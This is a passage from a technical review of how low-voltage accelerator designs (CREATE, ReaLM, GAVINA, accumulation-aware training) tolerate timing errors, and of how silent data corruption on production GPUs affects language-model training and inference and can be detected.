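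Other ways of handling errors did worse than CREATE in the same simulations. Running every calculation twice at least doubled energy use. At low voltages, TE-Drop skipped so many terms that the agent failed more often and took longer. With checksums, the chip had to repeat too much work below 0.85 V. CREATE used 35.0% less energy than the best of these methods on the wooden task and 33.8% less on the stone task.

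### Checking sums instead of clearing them

*ReaLM* describes a way to reduce the overhead of checksums. The method relies on the fact that the sum of a matrix multiplication's outputs can also be calculated from the inputs and the column sums of the weights. For weights of 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, the column sums are 4 and 6. With inputs 5 and 1, the outputs are 7 and 19, which add up to 26, the same as 4 × 5 + 6 × 1. If a late carry turns the 19 into 27, the two totals differ by 8.

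An ordinary checksum design repeats the calculation after every mismatch. The chip in *ReaLM* ignores small errors, counts the larger ones, and recalculates at the nominal voltage only when there are too many. The threshold came from experiments in which a few huge errors or many tiny ones did little harm in layers without a normalization step after them, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did serious damage.

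In a simulated 14-nanometre array, the method used 24.7% less energy than earlier methods in one layer type of LLaMA-3-8B, and up to 35.8% less in one layer type of OPT-1.3B. Layers before a normalization step had to stay at about 0.83 V, so the method saved only 2.4% to 3.4% there. The saving for a whole model is much lower than for the best layers, because the layers that tolerate errors best are small. Weighting the savings in LLaMA-3-8B by the size of each weight matrix, and leaving out the attention products, gives only about 11%. CREATE's planners saved far more, but compared with running at the nominal voltage, which is an easier baseline to beat.

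The same laboratory has also used this uneven tolerance to slow ageing. A chip that compensates for wear normally raises its voltage whenever signals start to arrive late, for instance from 0.90 to 1.02 V over ten years, but the higher voltage speeds up the wear. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators*, delay each increase until the errors would noticeably affect the model. They put the tolerable bit error rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, depending on the layer, and calculate that this reduces average power over the chip's life by 14.0%.

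All these models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, 2026) compared each of several models hardened against faults with the smaller error-free model that performs equally well. As the hardened models grew, they became less efficient up to a critical size and more efficient beyond it. McCourt conjectures that suitably trained language models could run on faulty, low-energy hardware.

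### Errors that repeat and memory that fails

CREATE's savings depend on errors that occur at random, whereas the overclocked FPGA array usually repeated its errors when it received the same inputs. Xie and colleagues compared two error models and found similar trends, but both models flip bits at random and differ only in which bits fail most often. Repeated errors could affect the controller in particular, because much of its tolerance comes from having a new chance to act correctly at every step. An agent standing in front of a tree sees nearly the same image at each step, and if the same late carry made it turn left every time, it might never hit the tree.

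This objection applies more to the voltage table than to the clearing circuit, which removes an oversized result whether or not the error repeats. The table describes one simulated design, but the lowest safe voltage varied by 31 mV across the three ZCU102 boards, three times the step size of CREATE's regulator, so each robot would need its own table.

Xie and colleagues lower only the array's voltage and rely on error correction for the memory, so they miss a large potential saving in memory power. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites measurements in which a 28-nanometre on-chip memory uses 71.6% less switching power at an error rate of one bit in 100.

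Unprotected memory with that error rate would be unusable for a language model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, randomly flipped stored weight bits in a small language model, OPT-125M, at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model worked almost normally in most of the 500 trials but became useless in 26. In the failures they traced, a single flipped weight was enough, because the model multiplied it by an unusually large activation. Rotating the weights helped here too, with no such failures in 1,000 trials. Activations stored in memory are also sensitive to errors. *SHIELD* (2026) reports that a language model's output deteriorated rapidly once more than one bit in a million was wrong, although the low-order digits of short-lived numbers tolerated error rates of up to 25%.

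Keeping memory at a safe voltage therefore seems right for the planner, but error correction may not be enough on a robot. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable voltage, changing temperature and radiation as causes of memory errors in devices such as self-driving cars and satellites. A chip that changes its array's voltage every few steps would have to keep those changes from disturbing the memory's supply.

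## Chips and networks designed together for low voltage

In CREATE, Xie and colleagues clear a sum only after an error has made it implausibly large. Two other recent designs determine in advance which bits can go wrong. Maras and colleagues train networks whose sums do not need the unreliable high-order bits, while Fornt and colleagues compute the more significant part of every product at a safe voltage. Both groups have simulated complete chip layouts but have not built a chip.

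### Slower clocks and fewer reliable bits

Maras and colleagues' array has 32 × 32 MAC units with 8-bit inputs and 24-bit sums, and each unit keeps its partial sum in place until the sum is complete. Their baseline is the same array running at 0.7 V and 2 GHz. Lowering the voltage to 0.5 V cuts the highest safe clock from 2.1 to 1.3 GHz. Process variation lowers it further to 1.0 GHz, because the slowest of the 1,024 units sets the limit for the array.

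At 0.5 V and 1.0 GHz, power falls from 254 mW to 90 mW, but the work takes twice as long, so the energy for each calculation falls by less than 30%. The $V^2$ rule would give a 49% reduction, but the memory stays at about 0.7 V and leakage current flows for twice as long. The energy-delay product (energy multiplied by time) is 45% higher than at 0.7 V. Maras and colleagues therefore want to run the clock faster than 1.0 GHz and give up the bits that fail.

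Those bits are at the top of the sum. With identical transistors, they are mainly the top seven, but when the threshold voltage varies, they include everything from about the 12th bit upward. Maras and colleagues attribute the wider spread to slow transistors that delay the first stages of a carry, so that every later stage receives it late. The table shows how many low-order bits remain reliable at each clock speed. The energy column is calculated from the published energy-delay products, and the last two columns are relative to 0.7 V and 2 GHz.

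| Clock at 0.5 V | Reliable bits | Largest sum they can hold | Power | Energy per operation | Energy-delay product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 GHz | 24 | 8,388,607 | 90 mW | 73% | 145% |
| 1.2 GHz | 22 | 2,097,151 | 109 mW | 74% | 124% |
| 1.4 GHz | 19 | 262,143 | 117 mW | 69% | 99% |
| 1.6 GHz | 17 | 65,535 | 124 mW | 64% | 80% |
| 1.8 GHz | 14 | 8,191 | 125 mW | 57% | 63% |
| 2.0 GHz | 11 | 1,023 | 120 mW | 49% | 49% |

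Power hardly changes above 1.4 GHz because the chip switches off more bits of the sum as the clock gets faster. A mask at the output of each accumulator removes the unreliable bits, and the chip stops the clock to the registers that hold them. Stopping the clock saves a useful amount of power because the registers and clock wiring account for about 35% of total power. The extra circuits add 1.7% to the area. All 24 bits remain available for layers that need them.

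In the simulations, 4-bit inputs corrupted the sum almost as often as 8-bit inputs. Both use the same 24-bit accumulator, where even a small sum such as −3 + 5 causes a long carry and temporary flips can reach any of the upper bits.

However, smaller inputs keep the correct sum small, so its upper bits only repeat the sign. The chip can discard those bits and read the sign from the highest reliable bit.

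### Training weights to fit the reliable bits

Masking works only if the correct sum fits into the bits that remain. Maras and colleagues ensure this with accumulation-aware training, which limits the size of the weights. The limit comes from Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues (2024), in *A2Q+*, who wanted to use narrower accumulators without overflow and were not concerned with timing errors. For activations with $N$ bits and sums with $P$ reliable bits, the integer weights $w_i$ that contribute to one output must satisfy

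$$\sum_i |w_i| \le \frac{2^P-2}{2^N-1}$$

and must also add up to zero.

Suppose the weights are 3, −2, 4 and −5, which add up to zero and whose absolute values add up to 14. If the activations are 4-bit numbers from 0 to 15, the sum is largest when the activations are 15 for the positive weights and 0 for the negative ones, which gives 15 × 7 = 105. The smallest possible sum is −105. Eight bits can hold any number from −128 to 127, so no input can cause an overflow. This is consistent with the formula, which limits the total of the absolute values to 254/15, or 16.9, for eight bits. For seven bits the limit is 8.4, which 14 exceeds, and a sum of 105 would be too large. The partial sums also fit in eight bits, since stopping early gives the same result as setting the remaining activations to zero.

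At 1.8 GHz the array has 14 reliable bits, so the limit with 4-bit activations is 16,382/15, or about 1,092. For an output that adds 576 products, a typical number in an image classifier, the weights can average up to 1.9 in size. With 8-bit activations, the limit drops to 64, so at least 512 of the 576 weights would have to be zero. The method therefore needs short activations, even though they do not prevent timing errors.

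Maras and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a penalty to the usual training objective for each output:

$$R = \max\Big(\sum_i |w_i| - \Phi,\ 0\Big)$$

$\Phi$ is the limit from the formula. The penalty is zero for weights within the limit and grows with any excess. The total penalty is multiplied by 0.001 so that the network still mainly learns its task, and layers already within the limit are frozen.

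The penalty does not make the weights add up to zero. If the weights in the example were 3, 2, 4 and 5, their sizes would still total 14, but the largest sum would be 210, which does not fit into eight bits. Colbert and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average from the weights during training and then rounding them towards zero. Maras and colleagues assume balanced weights, so some inputs could still cause an overflow unless another step in their training balances the weights.

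Limiting the weights can also reduce accuracy. Colbert and colleagues found that only about half of the outputs in two ordinary image classifiers already met the limit for 16-bit sums, and fewer than 10% met the limit for 12-bit sums. After training with 4-bit numbers, ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly with 16-bit sums, 75.7% with 14-bit sums and 72.0% with 12-bit sums. The smaller ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8% with 16-bit sums to 56.4% with 12-bit sums. Running a whole network at 2.0 GHz, where only 11 bits are reliable, would therefore probably reduce accuracy too much.

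### Choosing a clock for each layer

Maras and colleagues let each layer run at a different speed. They begin with 4-bit numbers in every layer except the first and last, which use 8 bits. If accuracy falls by more than one percentage point, they restore longer numbers, starting with the layers that take the least time. They then prune the network and retrain any layer that still exceeds its limit. If retraining is not enough, they slow the clock for that layer to gain more reliable bits. The procedure runs for 200 rounds, concentrating on the layers with the highest energy-delay product.

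| Network | Task | Energy saved compared with 0.7 V and 2 GHz | Energy saved compared with 0.5 V and 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Classifying small photographs | 41% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | Classifying photographs | 43% | 20% |
| ViT-B/32 | Classifying photographs | 38% | 14% |
| OPT-125M | Predicting text | 37% | 12% |

On average, the method used 39% less energy than the array at 0.7 V and lowered the energy-delay product by 23%. Together, these averages imply that the networks took about 26% longer to run than at 0.7 V. The image classifiers' accuracy stayed within one percentage point. The language model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose by less than one point.

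More than two-thirds of the energy saving came from lowering the voltage to 0.5 V, at which the array could run at 1.0 GHz without errors. The training and masking mainly improve speed. Without them, the networks would take twice as long to run as at 0.7 V, and their energy-delay product would be nearly twice that of the full method.

The baseline networks use 8-bit numbers and keep all their weights, so the comparison may favour the new design. Shorter numbers and pruning reduce switching at any voltage, so some of the saving might also appear at 0.7 V. A better baseline would be the same pruned network, using the same shorter numbers, at 0.7 V.

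The two transformers, ViT-B/32 and OPT-125M, gained less because many of their layers needed 6- or 8-bit weights and clocks of 1.4 to 1.8 GHz. Limiting the weights also doesn't help when a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies activations by other activations, so those calculations need a slower clock or some other protection.

The number of reliable bits also depends on a steady supply voltage. Maras and colleagues simulate variation in the transistors' dimensions and materials but do not mention voltage droops. If a droop made one more bit late in a layer with 14 reliable bits, that bit would probably be the one that now holds the sign. Flipping it would change the sum by 8,192, which is as large as any correct sum in that layer.

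### GAVINA and bit-by-bit multiplication

GAVINA, a 12-nanometre accelerator by Fornt and colleagues, splits each multiplication into steps of different importance and lowers the voltage only for the less important ones.

For example, 6 is 4 + 2 and 3 is 2 + 1, so 6 × 3 is the sum of 4 × 2, 4 × 1, 2 × 2 and 2 × 1. Each of these terms uses one bit from each number. Multiplying two bits requires just an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. The chip then shifts the result to give it the right weight, here 8, 4, 4 or 2.

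GAVINA does this for 73,728 pairs of bits at once. In each clock cycle, its array takes one bit position from the activations and one from the weights. The AND gates form 128 groups of 576, and adders count the ones in each group. Circuits outside the array shift the counts and add them up over successive cycles. The same hardware can multiply numbers of different lengths by using more cycles for longer ones, 16 for 4-bit numbers and 64 for 8-bit numbers.

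Late carries can still cause errors in the counts, and the high-order bits are still the most likely to fail, but the effect on the final sum depends on the cycle. In a 4-bit multiplication, a count that is wrong by 100 changes the final sum by 100 in the least significant cycle, but by 6,400 in the most significant cycle, where the count is multiplied by 64.

The chip therefore switches the array between 0.55 V, where it meets its timing, and 0.35 V, where errors occur. A setting called $G$ determines how many levels of significance, counted from the top, run at the higher voltage. A 4-bit multiplication has seven levels, with weights from 1 to 64. If the chip protects the top three, 6 of the 16 cycles run at 0.55 V and the other 10 at 0.35 V. Errors decreased exponentially as Fornt and colleagues protected more levels.

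Some layers, especially the first, are much more sensitive to undervolting than others. Fornt and colleagues measured the effect of undervolting each layer on the network's output, and used an optimisation program to choose a value of $G$ for every layer.

The test network was ResNet-18, which classified small photographs into ten classes. Power efficiency improved by up to 20%, equivalent to using up to about 17% less energy per operation, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Networks that used very few bits per number lost accuracy sooner, because rounding had already introduced errors.

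The most aggressive settings cut the array's power by a factor of up to 3.5, but they also reduced accuracy. The $V^2$ rule predicts a factor of 2.5, and the saving was perhaps larger because leakage falls too. The efficiency of the whole chip improved by a factor of only 1.96, because the memories and other circuits kept their usual voltage.

Using shorter numbers had a much larger effect. Even without undervolting, going from 8-bit to 2-bit numbers made the chip about 13 times as efficient, though such short numbers reduce accuracy.

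GAVINA needs a regulator that can change the voltage between cycles. Its clock runs at only 50 MHz, so a cycle lasts 20 ns, and Fornt and colleagues cite regulators that could make the 0.2 V change in about 2 ns. But they did not design the regulator, and their energy figures probably leave out its losses.

GAVINA's 17% saving is relative to a chip that already runs safely at a low voltage. The corresponding figure for Maras and colleagues is 16%, the average of the last column in their results above. Tolerating errors therefore saved a similar share of energy in both designs, although the design by Maras and colleagues also regained much of the speed lost at low voltage.

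### Are slow paths rare?

ThunderVolt, by Zhang and colleagues, depends on the assumption that circuits rarely use their slowest paths. Maras and colleagues call the worst case "the operational norm" in systolic arrays and expect a slow unit to make errors persistently. They contrast arrays with general-purpose processors, which may need an unusual series of instructions to use their slowest paths.

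In ThunderVolt's simulations, the timing error rate rose gradually as the voltage fell and differed greatly between layers. This suggests that units used their slowest paths in only some operations. If they had used them in nearly every operation, the error rate should have jumped as soon as those paths became too slow, and it should have varied little between layers. ThunderVolt does not report whether a few slow units caused most of the errors in its 50 simulated chips with process variation.

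Maras and colleagues modelled process variation in more detail and at a voltage closer to the threshold. Their simulations show how likely each bit is to be wrong, but not how often a given unit uses its slowest path. Their claim that errors persist is an inference from the array's regular structure. Elsewhere they describe the errors as transient and data-dependent, which does not fit well with a unit that fails all the time.

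A third group, Jia, Ju and Gu (2020), in *A Dynamic Timing Enhanced DNN Accelerator With Compute-Adaptive Elastic Clock Chain Technique*, simulated 128 MAC units recognising handwritten digits with a clock period of 1.43 ns. A single unit usually finished in about 1 ns and rarely used its slowest path. The slowest of eight units usually took about 1.1 ns, and the slowest of all 128 took about 1.3 ns. Jia and colleagues put the usable timing margin at 40% for one unit and 4% for the whole array. In most cycles, then, at least one unit was using a path close to the slowest, though not always the same unit.

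Jia and colleagues' measurements on their 65-nanometre chip support this. They gave each row of eight units its own clock and shortened the period when few bits of the activations changed. The chip ran up to 19% faster with correct results, or up to 11% faster when it worked as a systolic array. About nine percentage points of the 19% came from a different adjustment that did not depend on the data. The rest was possible only because rows did not always need the full clock period.

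The way data moves through an array may explain much of the disagreement. In Maras and colleagues' design, one unit performs all the additions for an output. If a slow unit is late in 1% of its additions, a sum of 576 products has a 99.7% chance of containing at least one late addition, so almost all of that unit's outputs would be wrong even though it rarely used its slowest path. In ThunderVolt's array, a partial sum passes through each unit only once, so the same slow unit would be late for only about 1% of the sums in its column.

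*READ*, by a different group of Zhang and colleagues, provides further evidence that timing errors depend on the data. It simulated an array that also keeps its partial sums in place. Across different units, layers and ways of moving data, timing errors were most common where partial sums changed sign most often. Reordering the additions to avoid sign changes reduced the error rate as much as 37.9-fold in one layer. Reordering would not help a unit that was late in every operation, so a slow unit's errors probably recur whenever a long carry does, which may be often but is not in every operation.

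Slow operations may be more common near the threshold voltage. In the simulation by Nadeem and colleagues, most delays formed four clusters, at about 20%, 45%, 65% and 120% of the clock period. If delays cluster this way on a real chip, a small drop in voltage could push a whole cluster past the clock period, and the error rate would jump instead of rising gradually.

To settle the question, researchers would need to build a large array with a separate counter for late results in every unit. Whatmough and colleagues used counters on their chip with eight MAC units to record how many words arrived late as the voltage fell, but their published error rates combine the units.

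Errors must be counted separately for each unit because an average could fit either explanation. In an array of 1,024 units, a timing error rate of 1% could mean that about ten units are always late, or that every unit is late once in 100 operations. ThunderVolt's counting circuit gives only a total, so it could not distinguish these cases. The test should also record whether the partial sum changed sign at each error. It should cover several chips because process variation puts the slow units in different places on each chip.

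If a few units cause most of the errors, the manufacturer could find those units during testing and avoid using them. If the errors are spread across the array and depend on the data, reordering the additions or predicting slow operations, as GreenTPU does, would be more useful. Masking should work in either case, as long as the errors stay within the masked bits.

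## Silent errors in production GPUs and large training runs

Chips also return wrong results at default voltage and clock settings. Engineers call this silent data corruption if the program finishes normally and nothing reports an error. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Meta described the problem in its processors and warned that tracing such errors can take months of engineering work.

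Google has since published figures for its whole fleet. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 5,000 in every million computing chips have a manufacturing defect that the factory tests missed. The industry aims for 500 or fewer. About 1,000 in a million silently corrupt data. That rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms, with no clear improvement over four generations.

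Most of these chips produce wrong outputs only occasionally. Among AI accelerators that Google knew to be defective, the median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked training, or about one every 45 days. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators with the average share of defective chips would have 16 of them, which at that rate would together produce a wrong output roughly every three days. Training teams have reported rates of the same order of magnitude. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on faulty GPUs, cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

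### How a chip at rated settings runs out of time

DVFS lets a chip choose among several clock frequencies, each with its own lowest permitted voltage. In *Silent Data Errors*, Singh, Chakravarty and colleagues explain why this voltage leaves little margin. Manufacturers set it as low as they can to save power, and they estimate it for each core from a few measurements because an exact search would take too long. Some chips therefore pass their tests with almost no slack, and a voltage droop or a few years of ageing can then make a signal late. A partly broken wire that conducts slowly can also make a signal late.

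Process variation alone can cause timing errors at low voltage. About one transistor in a billion has a threshold voltage six standard deviations from the average, so a chip with billions of transistors contains several. Suppose a 0.5 V supply exceeds the threshold by 0.175 V in an ordinary transistor and by only 0.025 V in an extreme one. By the usual gate-delay formula, with Singh and colleagues' exponent of 1.25, the extreme transistor's gate takes 11 times as long to switch as its neighbours. In a path of 20 otherwise equal gates, the slow gate adds about 52% to the delay. At 0.9 V it would add only about 2%, so a test at that voltage could easily miss the slow gate.

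Such chips may be fairly common. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment on Intel's 14-nanometre processors in which more thorough tests found 4,300 faulty chips per million that the standard tests had missed. About 1,400 of these failed only near their lowest permitted voltage.

### How much of the corruption comes from late signals

No published study seems to report what share of silent corruption in production GPUs comes from timing errors. Singh and colleagues offer what they call hints, namely that silent errors are more frequent at low voltages and low clock frequencies and increase as a chip ages. Both observations fit slow paths, but low voltage also makes stored bits easier to flip, so the first is not specific to timing. Singh (2023) writes in *Silent Error Corruption* that research points to timing errors from process variation as a significant contributor.

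Failure analysis has not settled whether timing causes these errors. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers, choosing those that look most worth investigating. The manufacturers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of them. Another 29% failed tests they had once passed, 28% had defects that existing tests did not cover, and 7% were damaged in transit. None of these categories separates timing from other causes. One hypothesis that Mitra and colleagues mention is that some chips fail only at certain voltages, temperatures and clock frequencies. They do not expect end-of-life ageing to cause the early failures, which usually come long before a chip is old.

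An intermittent error is not proof of a timing error either. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple processor in which one control signal always indicated that an input was ready. A multiplication started too early and used a zero, but an identical multiplication right after it gave the correct answer. The fault was constant and was not caused by signal delay. Slowing the clock at an unchanged voltage would be a better test, because it removes timing errors, as it did on the ZCU102 boards, but should leave a defect of this kind in place.

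### Three million hours of simulated GPU faults

Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, studied permanent defects, not timing errors. They simulated the gate-by-gate design of a production data-centre GPU, cut down to two of its many processor blocks. They used the stuck-at model, in which one wire stays at 0 or at 1 whatever its input. The simulated circuit ran 63 small programs that perform addition, multiplication and matrix multiplication in various number formats. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours.

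About 25,000 of the simulated faults led to silent corruption, while 28,000 made the GPU hang or raise an error. The silent cases contained some 600 million wrong values:

| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Other valid but wrong number | 48.31% |
| Plus or minus infinity | 0.62% |
| NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0) | 0.39% |

The zeros came mainly from faults in control circuits. Such a fault can stop a group of calculations, leaving the initial zeros in the output memory. In a real program that reuses its memory, the output would probably contain old data instead. The table also counts values rather than faults, so a few control faults can account for a large part of the zeros. A control fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of a block's output, while a fault in an arithmetic unit usually corrupted far less.

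Fewer than 40% of the other wrong numbers differed from the correct value in a single bit, probably because a wire inside an arithmetic circuit feeds many later gates. In binary, 0111 + 0001 is 1000. If the carry out of the lowest position is stuck at 0, the adder returns 0110, which has three wrong bits. Faults in the cache circuits that look up stored data also tended to change many bits, perhaps because they return a different number. By contrast, Tung and colleagues cite reports that 72% to 98% of bit-flip errors on ordinary processors affect one bit.

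Low-order bits flipped most often and exponent bits least. Tung and colleagues expect slow paths to produce similar patterns, because a late signal passes through the same gates to the same outputs. The errors may reach the same outputs, but not equally often, because a stuck wire is wrong whenever the correct value differs from the stuck one, whereas a late signal is wrong only if the value has just changed. In the droop simulations by Chang and colleagues, timing errors in arithmetic units almost never triggered an error report, so the stuck-at results may overstate how often slow arithmetic would trigger one.

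### Training with one faulty GPU

Tyagi and colleagues also began with permanent stuck-at faults, which they simulated in the design of NVIDIA's H100 to record more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then replayed the patterns in software on one of 16 real H100s while the group of GPUs trained GPT-2, an early language model, in versions with 124 and 355 million parameters. They varied the error rate, which is the chance that the fault occurs in any one training step. A rate of 1 means the fault is always active, and low rates stand in for defects that appear only under certain conditions, including late signals. Because the patterns still come from stuck wires, the low rates imitate how often a timing error might occur but not which bits it would change.

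In 7,664 complete training runs, 57% to 76% of the models ended with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free value, depending on model size and number format. The table gives the results for the smaller model. FP16 and bfloat16 have 16 bits, and FP8 has 8.

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Run crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
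| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These shares depend on the mix of error rates that the researchers chose, so they do not predict how often a real defect would ruin a run. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, although it crashed most often, because the runs that survived were almost as good as normal ones. An operator might agree, since a crash is easier to notice than a slightly worse model. Tyagi's team attributes the crashes to narrow number ranges. That explanation fits FP8 but not bfloat16, which has a much wider range than FP16.

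Training at error rates up to 1% gave perplexity indistinguishable from normal, and perplexity got worse only from 5% upward. Even with a fault in every step, the median perplexity in FP16 was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but one run in twenty ended above 192. Faults that began early in training did more damage than later ones.

The effect also depended on which calculation went wrong. In the forward pass, the network computes its output. In the backward pass, each layer computes how its own weights should change (the weight gradient) and what to pass back to the previous layer. Errors in weight gradients did little harm, but errors in the other two calculations caused crash rates of up to about 60%. Tyagi and colleagues point out that the GPUs average their weight gradients, which reduces one GPU's error to a sixteenth. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the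 gradients corrupted by a wrong output are averaged too. A wrong output or passed-back value probably does more harm because it corrupts the gradients of many layers instead of one.

Some faults never caused a crash, a NaN or a visible spike in the loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce. In some of these runs the loss settled slightly too high. In others it looked normal while the weights drifted steadily away from the fault-free run's. This drift alone does not prove harm, since any small change alters the path of training, but versions of the larger model with nearly normal perplexity also scored lower on two language tests.

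### Bit flips during training and use

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped chosen bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions while a single GPU trained language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The flips did not represent any particular defect or late signal. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Tung and colleagues' stuck-at faults reached exponent bits least often, so random flips across all bits may exaggerate the danger from such defects.

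When faults affected one sensitive exponent bit in every step, the loss after 1,000 steps rose from 4.30 to 7.38. With faults in one step in 10 on average, the loss was 4.77, and with one in 100 it was 4.33. Faults in one step in 1,000 made no difference. Tyagi and colleagues had found a similar tolerance for rare faults. The typical defective accelerator in Google's fleet produces one wrong output in 45 days, which is one in about 390,000 steps at ten seconds per step. If the tolerance also holds for other kinds of error, such a chip should do little harm to training. The danger would come from the few chips that fail much more often, or from a rare error large enough to disrupt the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights.

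A single error can do this in the backward pass. The common optimiser Adam changes a weight in each step by roughly

$$U=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the gradient, $v$ a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. If one huge gradient makes $v$ infinite, $v$ stays infinite, $U$ becomes zero and the weight never changes again. Most training runs prevent this by clipping, which scales all gradients down when their overall size exceeds a limit. If that size is itself infinite, however, the scaling factor is zero and the whole step's work is lost. In a large cluster, one faulty GPU could discard the work of thousands, because averaging does not make an infinite number finite.

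Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass fairly robust, but Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in its outputs were among the most harmful. The results may differ because Altenbernd's group flipped single bits in one part of the GPU, while Tyagi's group replayed error patterns that could corrupt whole blocks of numbers.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how generic, brief bit flips, of the kind radiation can cause, affect models in use rather than in training. Averaged over six small models, one random flip made 21.7% of runs crash or change their answer, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a failure, eight flips would cause at least one in 85.9% of runs, so the flips do not seem to make one another worse. Most failures were crashes. Flipping the highest exponent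 bit of a 32-bit number caused silent errors in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. Chai and colleagues counted any changed word or part of a word as an error, so some of the changed answers may still have been correct.

### What tolerance hides from operators

A faulty chip can be hard to notice when a deployed model absorbs most errors. Suppose 1,000 servers share the work equally and give the right answer 80% of the time. If one of them starts giving every user a wrong answer, average accuracy falls only to 79.92%. To find the fault, an operator would have to compare servers with one another, ideally on identical questions.

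An error during inference affects only the answer being computed, but a wrong update during training changes the weights from which all later updates start. In Altenbernd and colleagues' stress tests, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps.

Checking for NaN and infinity takes almost no compute, and many training programs already skip an update when the loss is NaN or infinite. Skipping these updates kept many of Tyagi and colleagues' FP16 runs from crashing. But only about 1% of the wrong values in the gate-level study were NaN or infinity. One NaN among thousands of wrong values can still expose a fault, but the check can't detect an error that stays finite.

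### What detection costs

Screening is cheapest before a chip goes into service, but manufacturers rarely spend more than a few minutes testing each one. On one of Google's large server platforms, a few days of tests before use found only 12% of the defective machines Google eventually identified. Later tests found 29%, crashes and other suspicious signs led to 49%, and checks within applications caught the remaining 10%.

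Artificial test programs can also miss defects that real work exposes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from training clusters and reports that such programs missed more than 60% of defective devices. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead describes checks that run during training, and draws on experience from 35 million GPU hours.

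Some newer chips can test their own circuits in the data centre using stored test patterns. For one such method, Mitra and colleagues cite a 1% increase in area, a 1% increase in power and a 3% loss of performance. How well the method finds slow paths depends on the test voltage, because which path is slowest may change with voltage.

Running every calculation twice doubles the computation, and correcting errors by majority vote triples it. Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only a sample, since a defective chip will err again. This works for the worst chips but is slow for typical defective ones. If 1% of the work were checked, the median defective accelerator would take about 12 years on average to produce an error that the check could detect.

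Repeating a computation on the same chip reveals an error only if the error does not repeat exactly. In the small overclocked FPGA array, errors usually did repeat exactly. Repetition works better on ordinary processors because their internal state changes between the two attempts. Vavelidou and colleagues inserted repeated instructions into test programs for Google's servers and found 39% more defective machines than the programs' own checks of their final results did. Only one of the defective servers they analysed failed a single-instruction test. The others failed only on longer sequences, some of them whole programs. A GPU's multiplier arrays may vary less between attempts, so repeating the work on a different GPU would be safer.

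Altenbernd and colleagues propose a method that recomputes a training step only when the size of the weight updates jumps suddenly. It added about 1% to the training time and brought the final loss back to normal in all three model sizes. But the researchers switched the faults off during the recomputation, so they did not test errors that recur. The method would also miss a slow drift that causes no jump.

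Checksums on matrix products, like those in *ReaLM*, need little extra arithmetic. Checking the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes less than 0.1% as many operations as computing it, though rereading the numbers takes additional time. Rounding makes the two totals it compares differ slightly even on a healthy GPU, so the check has to ignore small differences. The larger problem is that the checksums protect only matrix multiplication, which takes between 43% and 97% of the running time of language models, according to figures that Altenbernd and colleagues cite. They also describe an earlier attempt to use checksums on faulty production machines, which mostly failed to detect the corruption, probably because the faults were outside the matrix units.

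Replacing a faulty chip does not repair a model that it helped to train. The operator has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the first harmful error, but if the loss looked normal throughout, the training record may not show when that error occurred.
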